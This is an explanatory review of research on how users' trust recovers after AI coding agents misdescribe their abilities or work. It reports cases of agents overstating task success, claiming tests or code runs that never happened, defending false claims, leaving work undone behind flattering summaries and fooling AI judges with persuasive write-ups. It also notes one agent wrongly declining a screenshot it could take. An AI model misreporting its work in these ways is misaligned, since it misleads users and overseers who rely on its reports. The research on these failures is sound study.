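# Trust repair after users discover that an AI agent misdescribed itself

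## Trust, reliance and users' mental models

Trust repair is the attempt to restore a person's trust after something has damaged it. The idea comes from research on how people deal with each other, and researchers who study robots and automation have since adopted it. An AI agent can damage trust by giving a false self-description, an untrue or unsupported statement about its abilities or its work. The term applies whether the cause is a software fault, a bad guess or something that resembles an intention to mislead. What users do when they find out depends on several different things that people commonly call "trust".

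### What a delegating user depends on

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps and operates other software to do so. It is usually built around a large language model, a system trained to produce text. A coding agent asked to fix a bug, for instance, plans the work, edits files, runs commands and writes a summary. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers rarely follow each action. The summary therefore often becomes the main account of what changed. If the job runs over several sessions, the agent that resumes it also depends on such accounts.

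Few users have time to read the code instead of relying on the agent's summary. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 140 of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' output, and about half found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Only a quarter of the 116 respondents in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reported reading every line of AI-generated code thoroughly before running it. Because that figure is self-reported, the true share may well be lower.

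Agents describe themselves through ability claims and work reports. An ability claim is about what the agent can or cannot do, such as "I can run this project's tests on your machine." A work report is about what the agent did, checked or achieved, such as "I ran the tests and they all pass." A user can often test an ability claim on a small job. Because a work report concerns the past, checking it requires either a record of the work or repeating it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes the plan and the report, which the agent writes, from the log, which is the sequence of operations the agent executed. A report may contain no sign that it differs from the log.

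Suppose a coding agent changes part of a program and reports that all tests pass. (Tests are small programs that check whether the main one behaves as it should.) The user opens the log and finds that the agent ran none of them. The user then gives the same agent another task. When the agent reports on that task, the user has to decide whether to rely on the report.

After the discovery, the user still doesn't know whether the code is good. Even if every test passes when the user runs them, the report was false because it described a check that never took place. Yang and colleagues note more generally that an agent can accurately report unfinished work or misreport successful work. A similar real case occurred in *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both development cases, but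 the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. That is a milder failure than running nothing, but a user who read only the report would have had the same false assurance.

### The beliefs behind trust

The most widely used definition of trust was written about people at work, decades before AI agents. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. They expected trust to become more important as firms moved to self-directed teams, where a manager cannot watch everyone. A user who gives an AI agent a long task is in much the same position as that manager.

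On their account, a truster weighs three beliefs about the other party. Ability is the belief that the other party is skilled in a particular domain; someone who is excellent at analysis may be bad with customers. Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is the belief that the other party keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable, and trusters judge it partly by whether actions match words. The three can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust. People also differ in their general propensity to trust, which matters most before they know anything about the other party.

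The agent said it had run tests that it had not run, which bears on its integrity. The false report may equally bear on its ability, if the user concludes that the agent cannot keep track of what it has done. Researchers call the first reading an integrity violation and the second a competence violation. The same log entry, or the lack of one, can support either reading.

Mayer and colleagues limited their definition of trust to parties that the truster perceives as acting with volition, which raises the question of whether a machine can have integrity. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See adapted the idea to machines such as autopilots and process controllers. They defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent may be a person or a machine. They replaced the three beliefs with three kinds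 of information: performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it operates, and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). Process corresponds roughly to integrity and purpose to benevolence. In their view, automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers, and people may still attribute motives to it as it takes on human characteristics such as speech.

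Their scheme fits the example fairly well, since it separates whether the code works (performance) from whether the agent runs tests before reporting on them (process). A failure to run tests may not show up in performance for a long time. But the scheme has no place for sincerity. Rezaei Khavas (2021) notes in *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that work on automation concentrates on reliability and ability and leaves out worries about deception, which are central to research on trust between people. More recent work on robots therefore divides trust into a performance side (reliable, capable) and a moral side (sincere, ethical). When a colleague writes "all tests pass", people judge whether the statement is sincere. An agent can write the same sentence, so findings about machines that make no such statements may not apply well to it.

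### Distrust that still accepts, trust that still checks

Trust is a willingness to rely on the agent, while reliance is what the user does, whether that is accepting, checking, redoing or refusing the agent's work. Lee and See place several steps between the two. Beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a controller but lack the time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also affects reliance, since operators who trust themselves more than the machine tend to take manual control.

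Reliance without trust is common among users of AI. According to a 2025 Stack Overflow survey cited in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), 84% of developers use AI coding tools, and nearly half of those do not trust the output. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who compared explanations of electrical engineering from human and AI sources. The students used AI heavily despite doubting it, and consulted teaching staff less, though they trusted them more, because they feared looking incompetent. "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option," one explained. Eight interviews cannot show how widespread this pattern is, and the students were worried about wrong answers to engineering questions, not about an AI system that misdescribed its own work. But convenience would just as easily override the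 doubts of a developer with a deadline who has once caught an agent misdescribing its work.

Checking an agent's work is poor evidence that a user distrusts it. In the model that Mayer and colleagues propose, a person weighs trust against the perceived risk of a particular situation and takes the risk only if trust is greater. A developer with one fixed level of trust in an agent may therefore accept a change to a button's colour without testing it, but rerun every test after a change to the payment system. Observers of programmers have found what *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) calls a "trust but verify" routine, in which people take up the AI's suggestion but stay critical of it. One participant searched Google for a link that ChatGPT had already supplied correctly. An observer could not tell from the search alone whether the participant acted out of habit, prudence or suspicion.

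Trust is awkward to measure. Research on robots usually relies on questionnaires, but Rezaei Khavas warns that people report more trust in hypothetical situations than they show when something is at stake. Researchers who measure behaviour instead have to decide which acts count as trusting. Records of real conversations preserve what users write next but, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) observes, largely omit their private beliefs and later decisions. A user may also accept a sound result either after examining the evidence or because the interface invites deference, and *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) finds that purely behavioural tests miss this difference. A rise in trust ratings after an apology is therefore weak evidence about whether users will stop checking the agent's work.

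A user's mental model, which is distinct from both trust and reliance, is their working picture of what the agent can do, how it behaves and when it fails. Two developers who discover the unrun tests might give the agent the same low score on a questionnaire but have quite different mental models. One thinks the agent skips tests when they take too long to run, and therefore knows which reports to check. The other thinks nothing the agent writes about its own work is reliable, and so has no reason to trust one report more than another.

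Research on older automation suggests that users' mental models matter a good deal. Lee and See review experiments in which people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand, and others in which a small unpredictable fault damaged trust more than a large constant one. Operators could work around an error they understood. Those faults were in controlling equipment, and operators could learn the size of the error through repeated use, whereas a false work report hides the information the user would need to learn from. Explanations can help in principle. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) cites evidence that explaining a system's behaviour improves users' mental models, and that better models go with more appropriate trust. But if the explanation comes from the agent the user already doubts,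 the user has to decide whether to believe that too.

### Calibration, and what a repair is for

Whether a user relies too much on an agent depends on how reliable the agent is on that kind of task or claim. Calibration is the match between reliance and reliability. Lee and See apply the term to trust, and plot a person's trust against the machine's capability. The two match along the diagonal. Points above it represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust.

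In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named the corresponding errors in conduct misuse, meaning overreliance on automation, and disuse, meaning its neglect or underuse. In one case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a malfunctioning navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Disuse tends to be less conspicuous, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Users of coding agents can make both errors. Of 435 work reports that Yang and colleagues annotated, 162 contained at least one false or unsupported claim and 273 contained none that they could identify, so users would often be wrong if they believed every report or if they believed none.

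Trust that is right on average can still be poorly calibrated. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of people who took advice from AI and stress that appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. Someone who accepts all the advice of a highly accurate system will do well on the task without judging any of it. Lee and See use a related term, functional specificity, for trust that follows the capability of each part of a system instead of the whole. Mayer and colleagues similarly write that the question "Do you trust them?" needs completing with "trust them to do what?" For example, an agent might write excellent code but give unreliable accounts of its testing. A user whose trust was functionally specific would keep the code and rerun the tests.

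A trust violation is an event that the user sees as a breach of what they expected of the agent. Trust repair is whatever the other party then does to restore trust, a definition that Esterwood (2023) gives for robots in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*. Verbal repair uses apologies, explanations, denials or promises. Behavioural repair uses changed conduct, corrected work or evidence that the user can check. The violations in this research are mostly simple mistakes. In Esterwood's simulated warehouse, for example, the team loses time and points when a robot presents a box with the wrong serial number, but the robot makes no false statement about its own work.

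Studies of repair commonly treat recovered trust as success, which is reasonable only when the machine deserves that trust. Denials show the problem most clearly, since Esterwood lists them among the standard repairs and reports the hypothesis that they work by misinforming. An honest apology can mislead too. Suppose the coding agent apologises for the unrun tests and the user goes back to accepting its reports. If the agent still reports tests it has not run, the apology has led a user with well-founded doubts into misuse. If its developers have since changed it to attach the recorded output to every test result, a user who still reruns everything is wasting effort, and the same apology would do some good. A trust questionnaire could show the same recovery in both cases.

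## False self-descriptions and how users discover them

In records of real use, agents that misreport their work most often overstate what it achieved. Agents also sometimes report work they never did, like the tests in the earlier example.

### What agents misreport

Yang and colleagues looked for agents' false claims in *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of some 6,000 sessions between open-source developers and coding agents. They kept a case only if the user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted the error or corrected it. This left 395 claims. They compared these with the agents' own records, established what was wrong with 339, and sorted those into four categories.

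| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent reports that a drop-down list is in place, but other controls on the same page still need typed text. |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reports 14 pending to-do items. The folder holds ten. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent states that a program prints no closing message in trial mode. The user produces a trial run that contains one. |
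| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent reports a fix as "deployed and healthy", but the health check describes an older version. |

Some claims belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

Overstated success took three forms. In 110 claims, the agent said a job was complete when part of it was missing. In 71, it promised behaviour that the code did not deliver under at least one condition the promise covered. In 56, it treated an intermediate step as proof of the final result. For instance, one agent tested a rebuilt plugin (an add-on to a larger program) against a stand-in for that program. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

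Only 13 of the 339 claims misstated whether or when the agent had done something, or what that action had changed. The claim about the unrun tests would belong in this group. The true share may well be larger, because users raised all of these cases, and a developer whose code works has little reason to ask whether the tests ran.

An agent can do much of the work it was asked to do and still report the result falsely. In one case, a developer wanted an agent to update a pull request (a proposal to add changes to a project) that drew its changes from a contributor's fork (a separate copy of the project). The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests, which all passed, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded to a new branch of the main project instead of to the fork, so the pull request had not changed. The user saw that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned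 the report. The agent then tried another branch name, which also had no effect, before it found the fork, uploaded the work there and confirmed that the conflicts were gone. Rerunning the tests would not have revealed the mistake, because they would have passed again.

Some false reports begin when a tool fails and the agent does not notice. A broken database, file system or web service may return something that looks like an ordinary answer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) traces invented results to the moment when an agent first accepts faulty data without detecting the problem. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tool had failed stated a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases, depending on their instructions. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure, and agents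 that received a clear signal reported it honestly. Because these experiments used failing tools, the percentages do not carry over to everyday use, but the results suggest that many false reports do not require a decision to mislead.

### How often it happens

Users cannot object to false claims they do not notice, so Yang and colleagues estimated frequency separately. They drew 500 sessions at random, took one work report from each session that had one, and checked it against the record whether or not anyone had complained. As mentioned earlier, 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Of these, 62 contained one, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more. The threshold is low, since a single unsupported statement is enough and a miscounted to-do list counts as much as a fix that never reached its users.

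Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, covered far more conversations, but only the problems that users raised in them. They used a language model to search 20,574 sessions, more than a quarter of them from SWE-chat, for "misalignment", which they define as a breakdown that becomes visible because the developer corrects the agent or objects. They identified 16,118 episodes. Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of these, less often than violated instructions (38.33%) and misread intentions (26.95%). The 22.58% is a share of episodes in which something had already gone wrong, so it doesn't directly measure how many sessions or reports are affected. It amounts to roughly 3,600 episodes, or about 18 for every 100 sessions, though one session can contain several.

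Inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of misalignment episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but false reports did not necessarily become more frequent. The overall rate of misalignment per user turn fell over the same period, so the share of false reports would grow even if they only declined more slowly than coding errors. Part of the growth may also come from a change in how people use agents. Command-line sessions make up more of the later data, and inaccurate self-reporting accounts for 26.66% of episodes in those sessions, compared with 20.36% when developers use an agent inside a code editor. Within each group alone, the increase was not statistically significant.

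Researchers who searched SWE-chat in August 2026 for severe overselling found it in 1.8% of sessions, far below Yang and colleagues' 37.24%. Most of the gap comes from the stricter threshold. To count as severe, a misleading claim had to be flagrant, as when an agent reads an error message and reports success, or have serious consequences, as when untested code goes live under a false assurance. Honest mistakes and doubtful cases did not count as flagrant. The miscounted to-do list and the misdirected upload would probably not count as severe. Counting by session does not explain the gap, because a session may contain many reports and one bad report is enough to count it, which should raise the figure. The unit matters more in the comparison with Tang and colleagues, whose 22.58% is a share of noticed failures, not of sessions.

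The three figures are also not fully independent, because all draw on SWE-chat in whole or in part. They therefore overrepresent developers who chose to publish their logs, and Tang and colleagues found that Claude models accounted for 94.9% of the SWE-chat responses they annotated. It is unclear how well the figures describe other agents or work inside companies.

The problem may be worse on harder tasks. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt described long, largely unsupervised runs with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and then claimed to have finished. Its reports tended to be long lists of completed items, sometimes with check marks, that omitted or played down the gaps. In one case, the agent was asked to convert a program to a different way of running. It wrote new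 versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, and called this an "additive approach". The existing tests passed because they ran only the unchanged code. The essay reports one person's experience, and it warns that such usage is unusual and that these problems are probably far less common in closely supervised, ordinary programming.

### False claims about ability

Field data provide much less evidence about ability claims than about work reports. Conversation logs mostly show agents carrying out tasks, where an agent that says "I can do that" soon reports that it has done it.

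In an early case, the research organisation Transluce reported in 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 claimed to have run code that it had no means of running, and defended the claim when challenged. The claim misdescribed both the work o3 had done and what it was able to do. A user who knew that o3 had no tool for running code could have rejected the claim without checking any of the work, while other users would also have had to weigh the model's defence.

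Agents can also understate what they can do. Tang and colleagues mention an agent that declined to take a screenshot although it had access to Playwright, a tool that can take them. These errors are easy to miss because a user who accepts the refusal and takes the screenshot by hand never sees anything fail.

An agent that starts a task is in effect claiming that it can do it, though a user would see only an agent getting to work. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested such claims in the laboratory. Nine models had to judge, before starting, whether a task was feasible after a tool it needed had been removed. To identify the necessary tools, the researchers ran each task with three strong models and noted which tools every successful run used. Removing these produced 1,036 tasks that should have been impossible, and human checkers agreed for over 94%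 of a sample. GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead in 23.5% of cases on average, and Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, in 73.9%. On a set of retail and airline service tasks with long chains of steps, one model went ahead 99.1% of the time.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured this confidence in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks and, for each model, asked a separate agent built on the same model to estimate the chance of success. After reviewing the finished work, the GPT-5.2-Codex agent estimated a 73% chance on average, while the true success rate was 35%. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini's estimates before work began averaged 99%.

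Estimates made before the work started separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made afterwards, when more information was available, though the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution raises the reviewing agent's confidence. When they told the agent to look for bugs, its confidence fell closer to the true success rate. In one case, a reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success. Another reviewer, which was looking for faults, noticed that a later step would discard the new data and gave the fix, which did fail, a 25% chance.

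In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested was overconfident, and that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. Most could still tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Some, but not all, became less overconfident after failing.

Users would have trouble catching this sort of error. One failure is consistent with an estimate of 77%, so the estimate looks wrong only after repeated failures on similar tasks. The researchers also had to ask for these estimates, which agents seldom volunteer. In ordinary use, an agent with an inflated estimate is more likely to offer confidently to do the job, and users may blame the later failure on the difficulty of the task.

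Users have no practical way to test other self-descriptions, such as a claim to be sentient. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, and classified 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as misrepresenting the chatbot as sentient. The researchers sought out people who had been harmed, so the percentage can't be used to estimate how common such messages are in ordinary use. Sentience is not an ability like running code, so no failed task could have exposed the claim, even though logs in this sample often ran to thousands of messages.

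### Four routes to discovery

Users can learn that an agent's self-description is false when a result fails, when they inspect the work, when the agent admits it, or when a third party points it out. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues sort their cases this way, so their examples illustrate these routes but don't show which is most common.

A failed result is hard to overlook. In one of Tang and colleagues' cases, a developer asked an agent to recheck a job item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten tasks were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a column the feature needed. Greenblatt had a similar surprise with a set of new machines. The setup script had printed errors, but the agent reported the job as done, and the problem emerged only when someone tried to use the machines.

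When a result fails, the user learns that the work is faulty but still has to find out whether the agent could have known, whether it ran the check it described, and whether something broke afterwards. Users won't discover a false report this way if the work happens to be sound.

Users can discover such reports by comparing the claim with something other than the outcome, which does not always require reading the whole log. One user noticed the to-do error because the numbers looked odd. After the agent had added four items, the user asked, "wait, how did we suddenly go from 6 pending to 14?" Looking at the pull request was enough to reveal the misdirected upload. Users of coding agents seem fairly watchful. According to *SWE-chat*, they push back in 44% of turns, although this includes interruptions and corrections of every kind. Many of the other errors in Yang and colleagues' collection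 would have been harder to spot. For example, to discover that a health check described an older version of a service, a user must compare version numbers that the report may not mention.

Agents usually admit a false self-description after the user asks a question. Greenblatt found that an agent that had just announced success would immediately say it had not finished when asked "did you complete the full instructions?" In another case, an agent displayed a sample of a dataset it had built without mentioning that the questions contained part of the solution, but pointed this out as soon as Greenblatt asked about issues. A direct question is therefore an easy check, at least with those models, though the o3 case shows that an agent can also respond by defending its original claim.

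Unprompted admissions look rare in the field data, but the data are poorly suited to finding them. Only 9.33% of the misalignment episodes of all types that Tang and colleagues collected reached a visible resolution. Among those, the agent fixed the problem after the user pushed back in 91.49%, the developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself unprompted in 2.99%. Some of the other 90.67% of episodes may also have been resolved, since people report problems more readily than they confirm that a problem has gone away. The 2.99% figure is also biased downwards, because an episode entered the collection only if the developer objected or corrected the agent at some point. An agent that admitted a problem before the user said anything would not appear.

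An agent's admission is also a statement about its own work, and may be wrong. Yang and colleagues left 56 of their 395 claims uncategorised because the records did not establish the state of the work, even though the agent had conceded the point in every case. A user who presses an agent into an admission still needs to check it against the record, as with the original claim.

Third parties can catch false self-descriptions in places users do not look. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which outside evaluators told an agent to email a new employee and attach the company handbook. The agent wrote that the handbook was attached, but its tool call contained no attachment. An AI judge caught the discrepancy by comparing the message with the tool call. In real use, the new employee would probably have discovered it. A second agent in the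 same evaluation reported a flight booking as complete without confirming it, then created two real calendar entries with flight numbers and a "confirmed" status. A traveller who checked the agent's report against the calendar would have found false support for it.

The third party that discovers a false claim can also be software. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares the claims of completion made by agents handling customer service and everyday apps with the actual state of the system. Rates of false success ranged from 13% to 89% across models. In one set of tests, the rate was 44–52% where only the agent could act on the system, but 3% where an independent process could verify what the agent had done.

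Judges that read the agent's account are less dependable. AI judges in the same work tended to treat confident language as evidence of success in one set of tests and long sequences of actions in the other, though neither shows that the task is finished. Redwood Research similarly reports that a second AI often detected that the first had overstated its work, but persuasive write-ups sometimes misled it, occasionally even when its instructions described the exact form of cheating to look for. Yang and colleagues' automated checker, FaithDetector, instead compares individual claims with the work records.

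### After the user objects

Yang and colleagues could follow 286 cases from the first false report to the last activity that addressed it. Handling them took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes. A few long cases raise these averages. The median was three turns and 5.57 minutes, while a tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. These times cover only the periods when the agent was responding or running tools, not the time users spent reading, thinking and typing. Much of the activity went into finishing the work, such as getting the misdirected upload to the fork, as well as correcting the account of it.

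Users in these cases also expressed dissatisfaction more often, in 40.28% of 849 messages, compared with 17.90% of 849 messages from other SWE-chat sessions. A language model labelled the emotions in the messages, and the researchers reviewed its labels. Part of the difference comes from how the cases were selected, since each begins with a complaint. Excluding these first challenges, the share was still 30.71%. This does not establish that the false reports caused the dissatisfaction. Most of these users also had software that did not work, which is irritating even when an agent reports it honestly, and the comparison messages were not matched by task stage.

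The selection of cases limits what the follow-up can show about trust, because in every case the user objected and the agent then conceded. The sample omits users who noticed a falsehood and silently redid the work, as well as those whose agent defended itself as o3 did. Some dissatisfied users in the sample kept working with the agent but checked it more closely. One reran the build, tried it with fresh data and reported that it was "broken still". Another, after several failed repairs, offered to move the session to a Windows machine so that the agent could look for the fault there. Users who gave up altogether are harder to find, because developers who abandon a session's results may leave no public log of it.

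## Mistake or dishonesty: how users explain the false claim

A developer who finds that an agent never ran the tests it claimed to have run might blame poor record-keeping, which makes the false report a competence violation, or dishonesty, which makes it an integrity violation. Both terms describe the user's explanation, which may be wrong about the agent. The explanation matters because trust, at least between people, recovers better from a mistake than from a lie.

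### Why one lie counts for more than one failure

People tend to treat a single failure as weak evidence of general inability, but a single lie as strong evidence of dishonesty. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) explain this in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* with a model by the psychologists Reeder and Brewer. Most people assume that skilled people sometimes do poor work but unskilled people never do excellent work, so one success is better evidence about skill than one failure. They also assume that honest people never lie, while dishonest people tell the truth when it benefits them or when someone is watching, so a lie is better evidence about honesty than a true statement. In the paper's example, a baseball player who hits one home run is still seen as a home-run hitter after later strikeouts, and someone who embezzles once is still seen as an embezzler after years without stealing.

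In the case of the unrun tests, the model predicts that a series of accurate reports can restore the trust of a user who thinks the agent made a mistake. The same reports should do less to reassure a user who thinks the agent lied, because a dishonest agent would also report accurately whenever the tests had passed.

Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online journal, compares two friends who each have a rented film to return. One forgets to send it back. The other tells you he has sent it back, but then you see the disc on top of his television. Both films are late, but the second friend has also told you something false, so you might hesitate to believe him the next time he says he has done something.

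### One tax return, two accusations

Kim and colleagues tested the distinction by keeping the event the same and changing its alleged cause. Participants played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant and watched a video of an interview. The recruiter mentioned that the applicant's references had accused her of filing a return that understated a client's capital gains. The alleged cause was that she had not known the relevant tax rules in one version, and that she had done it on purpose in the other.

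A pilot study with 71 students measured trust on seven-point scales just before and just after the accusation. The accusation of ignorance lowered the applicant's rated competence from 5.64 to 2.68, and the accusation of dishonesty lowered her rated integrity from 5.11 to 2.14. These drops are almost the same size, so the asymmetry does not appear immediately after the accusation. Each accusation also lowered the other rating. Rated integrity fell from 5.32 to 3.51 even when the recruiter alleged only ignorance. Kim and colleagues suspect this happened because the video stopped before the applicant could answer, which left participants wondering what else might come out. A developer who has just found a false report and heard no explanation is in much the same position.

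The difference appeared once the applicant responded. In the first main study, with 200 students, she either apologised, taking responsibility and saying it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics. A second study, with 444 students, added an official ruling that she was guilty or innocent. The students rated her integrity as follows.

| Accusation | Alleged cause | After an apology | After a denial |
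|---|---|---|---|
| Unproven | Ignorance | 5.32 | 4.27 |
| Unproven | Dishonesty | 2.73 | 4.39 |
| Proved | Ignorance | 4.60 | 2.62 |
| Proved | Dishonesty | 2.63 | 2.72 |
| Disproved | Ignorance | 5.34 | 5.07 |
| Disproved | Dishonesty | 3.39 | 5.30 |

While the accusation was unproven, an apology worked better than a denial if the applicant was accused of ignorance, and a denial worked better if she was accused of dishonesty. An apology admits guilt, which does little damage if the offence was a mistake but a great deal if it was a lie. The pattern held for participants' willingness to hire the applicant and for the responsibilities they would give her, but in the first study it did not extend to their ratings of her competence or their general willingness to take risks with her.

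The applicant who denied a mistake and was then found guilty is the closest parallel to an agent that misdescribed itself. Her integrity rating was 2.62, about as low as that of an applicant proved to have cheated. Misfiling the return was only an error, but her denial was a false statement about her own conduct, and the ruling exposed it. A user who has the log has similar proof that the agent's claim was false. If the agent defends its claim about the tests, as o3 defended its claim to have run code, the user could see a lie where they would otherwise have accepted a mistake.

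Proof does not always make a denial backfire to this extent. *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis, 2017) reports that result for a company accused of corruption. Even in Kim and colleagues' second study, participants rated the cheating applicant's integrity about the same whether she had apologised or denied cheating, though they were much more willing to hire her if she had apologised (4.07 against 2.82).

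The participants were judging a stranger whose error had not harmed them, and the recruiter had told them which kind of violation it was. Kim and colleagues point out that real violations are often ambiguous enough to support either explanation, and that the explanation people choose may largely determine whether trust can recover.

### Whether good conduct repairs the damage of a lie

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, put participants' own money at stake and followed their trust over time. In each of seven rounds, 262 participants received $6, which they could keep or pass to a partner. Passed money tripled to $18. The partner appeared to decide how much to return, but the moves were scripted to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9, an even split, in the other five. Half the participants also received handwritten notes before the first two rounds, falsely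 saying that the partner would return $12. Before the third round, some participants in each half received an apology, a promise to return $9 every time, or both.

Among participants who received no message before the third round, those who had read the false notes were no less willing to pass in that round than those who had not. As the partner kept returning $9, trust recovered well in participants who had only been short-changed, but much less in those who had also been lied to. By the sixth round, the estimated difference in the chance of passing was 36 percentage points. The statistical model's long-run estimate was 37 points, though that figure extrapolates beyond the rounds anyone played. The lie mainly affected how well trust recovered, as did the alleged dishonesty in the hiring study.

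A promise raised the chance of passing in the third round by 58 percentage points among participants who had not been deceived, but by only about 7 points among those who had. The benefit faded, and by the sixth round the partner's conduct had restored trust about as well without a promise as with one. An apology alone had no detectable effect in either group, although Schweitzer and colleagues note that the apology they tested did not mention the deception, explain it or offer any compensation. At the end, participants rated the partner's trustworthiness, integrity, honesty and reliability on a seven-point scale. Among those who had received a promise and seen the partner keep it for five rounds, the average rating was 4.77 for participants who had not been deceived earlier and 2.65 for those who had.

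The experiment does not completely separate the effect of the lie from the effect of losing money. The false notes raised the chance of passing in the second round by 35 percentage points, so more of the deceived participants handed over their $6 and got nothing back. But participants who trusted the partner early on tended to recover their trust faster, which makes the larger losses a less likely explanation.

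Trust was probably easier to recover in the game than it would be with an AI agent. Participants saw what the partner returned, or would have returned, even in rounds when they kept their money, whereas a developer who stops using an agent sees none of its later good conduct. Participants also discovered every false note within minutes, and they could recognize a $9 return without checking anything. A developer has to check an agent's report that all tests pass to know whether it is accurate.

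### When the other party is a machine

The robot experiment most similar to these involved a broken promise. In *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019), 82 people played a shooting game against a small humanoid robot called Echo. Echo promised not to use a power-up that froze the other player's spaceship, and then used it. For half the participants it exclaimed "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" and for the others "Yes! You're immobilized!" After the round it either apologised or denied having pressed the button.

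Participants then got their own power-up, which they could use to freeze Echo or to take extra points, the more profitable choice. Of those who had heard Echo celebrate, 45.0% froze it, compared with 21.4% of those who had heard it say it pressed the wrong button. The share reached 60% when Echo celebrated and then denied everything. The difference between the two explanations disappeared at participants' later opportunities to retaliate. Because the celebrating robot gloated as well as breaking its promise, some participants may have been retaliating for the gloating.

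Trust ratings after the game partly matched the hiring study. Trust was highest, at 3.54 out of 7, when Echo blamed the wrong button and then apologised. It was 2.73 when Echo blamed the button and then denied pressing it, and 2.88 when Echo celebrated and then apologised. After celebration, denial had no clear advantage over apology. Denial was odd here because it contradicted what Echo had exclaimed a minute before.

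Quinn (2018), in *Exploring the Efficacy of Social Trust Repair in Human-Automation Interactions*, analysed data from 65 students who played a taxi driver choosing customers with the help of an automated assistant called TED, which failed in a fifth of the trials. In one block of trials, TED's messages attributed the failures to its limited ability, such as a failure to read its traffic feed. In the other, they said TED had put the company first, for instance by sending a better-rated driver to protect the firm's reputation. When TED apologised, participants' trust averaged 69.68 out of 100 after the failures of ability and 61.61 after the self-serving ones. When it denied fault, the averages were 66.76 and 71.18, which was not a reliable difference.

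The first comparison fits the research on people, but it does not show that apologies repaired trust, because Quinn measured trust only after each block and every group received a repair message. It is also doubtful that participants saw the self-serving failures as breaches of integrity. In a check on the first 20 people, the type of failure made almost no difference to how they rated TED's integrity. That sample is too small to settle the point, but the students may have seen favouring the company's reputation as ordinary business practice.

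*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) compared trust violations by human and robot guides. Forty-four students each carried out two missions in a military video game, half with a human guide and half with a robot, following a guide who could detect explosives. On each mission an explosion went off ahead of them, and the guide then explained why. The guide blamed an error on one mission ("My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive") and on the other said it had chosen the quickest route and accepted the risk.

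Students rated the guide's ability, benevolence and integrity, the three beliefs in Mayer and colleagues' model, on five-point scales. When students were told the failure was an error, benevolence ratings rose from 3.1 to 3.8 and integrity ratings from 3.0 to 3.8, close to where they had started. When they were told it was a choice, integrity ratings barely changed (3.1 to 3.2) and benevolence ratings fell further, from 3.2 to 2.7. Ability ratings partly recovered in both cases. Some students blamed the sensor rather than the guide carrying it, much as a developer might blame the testing tool rather than the agent.

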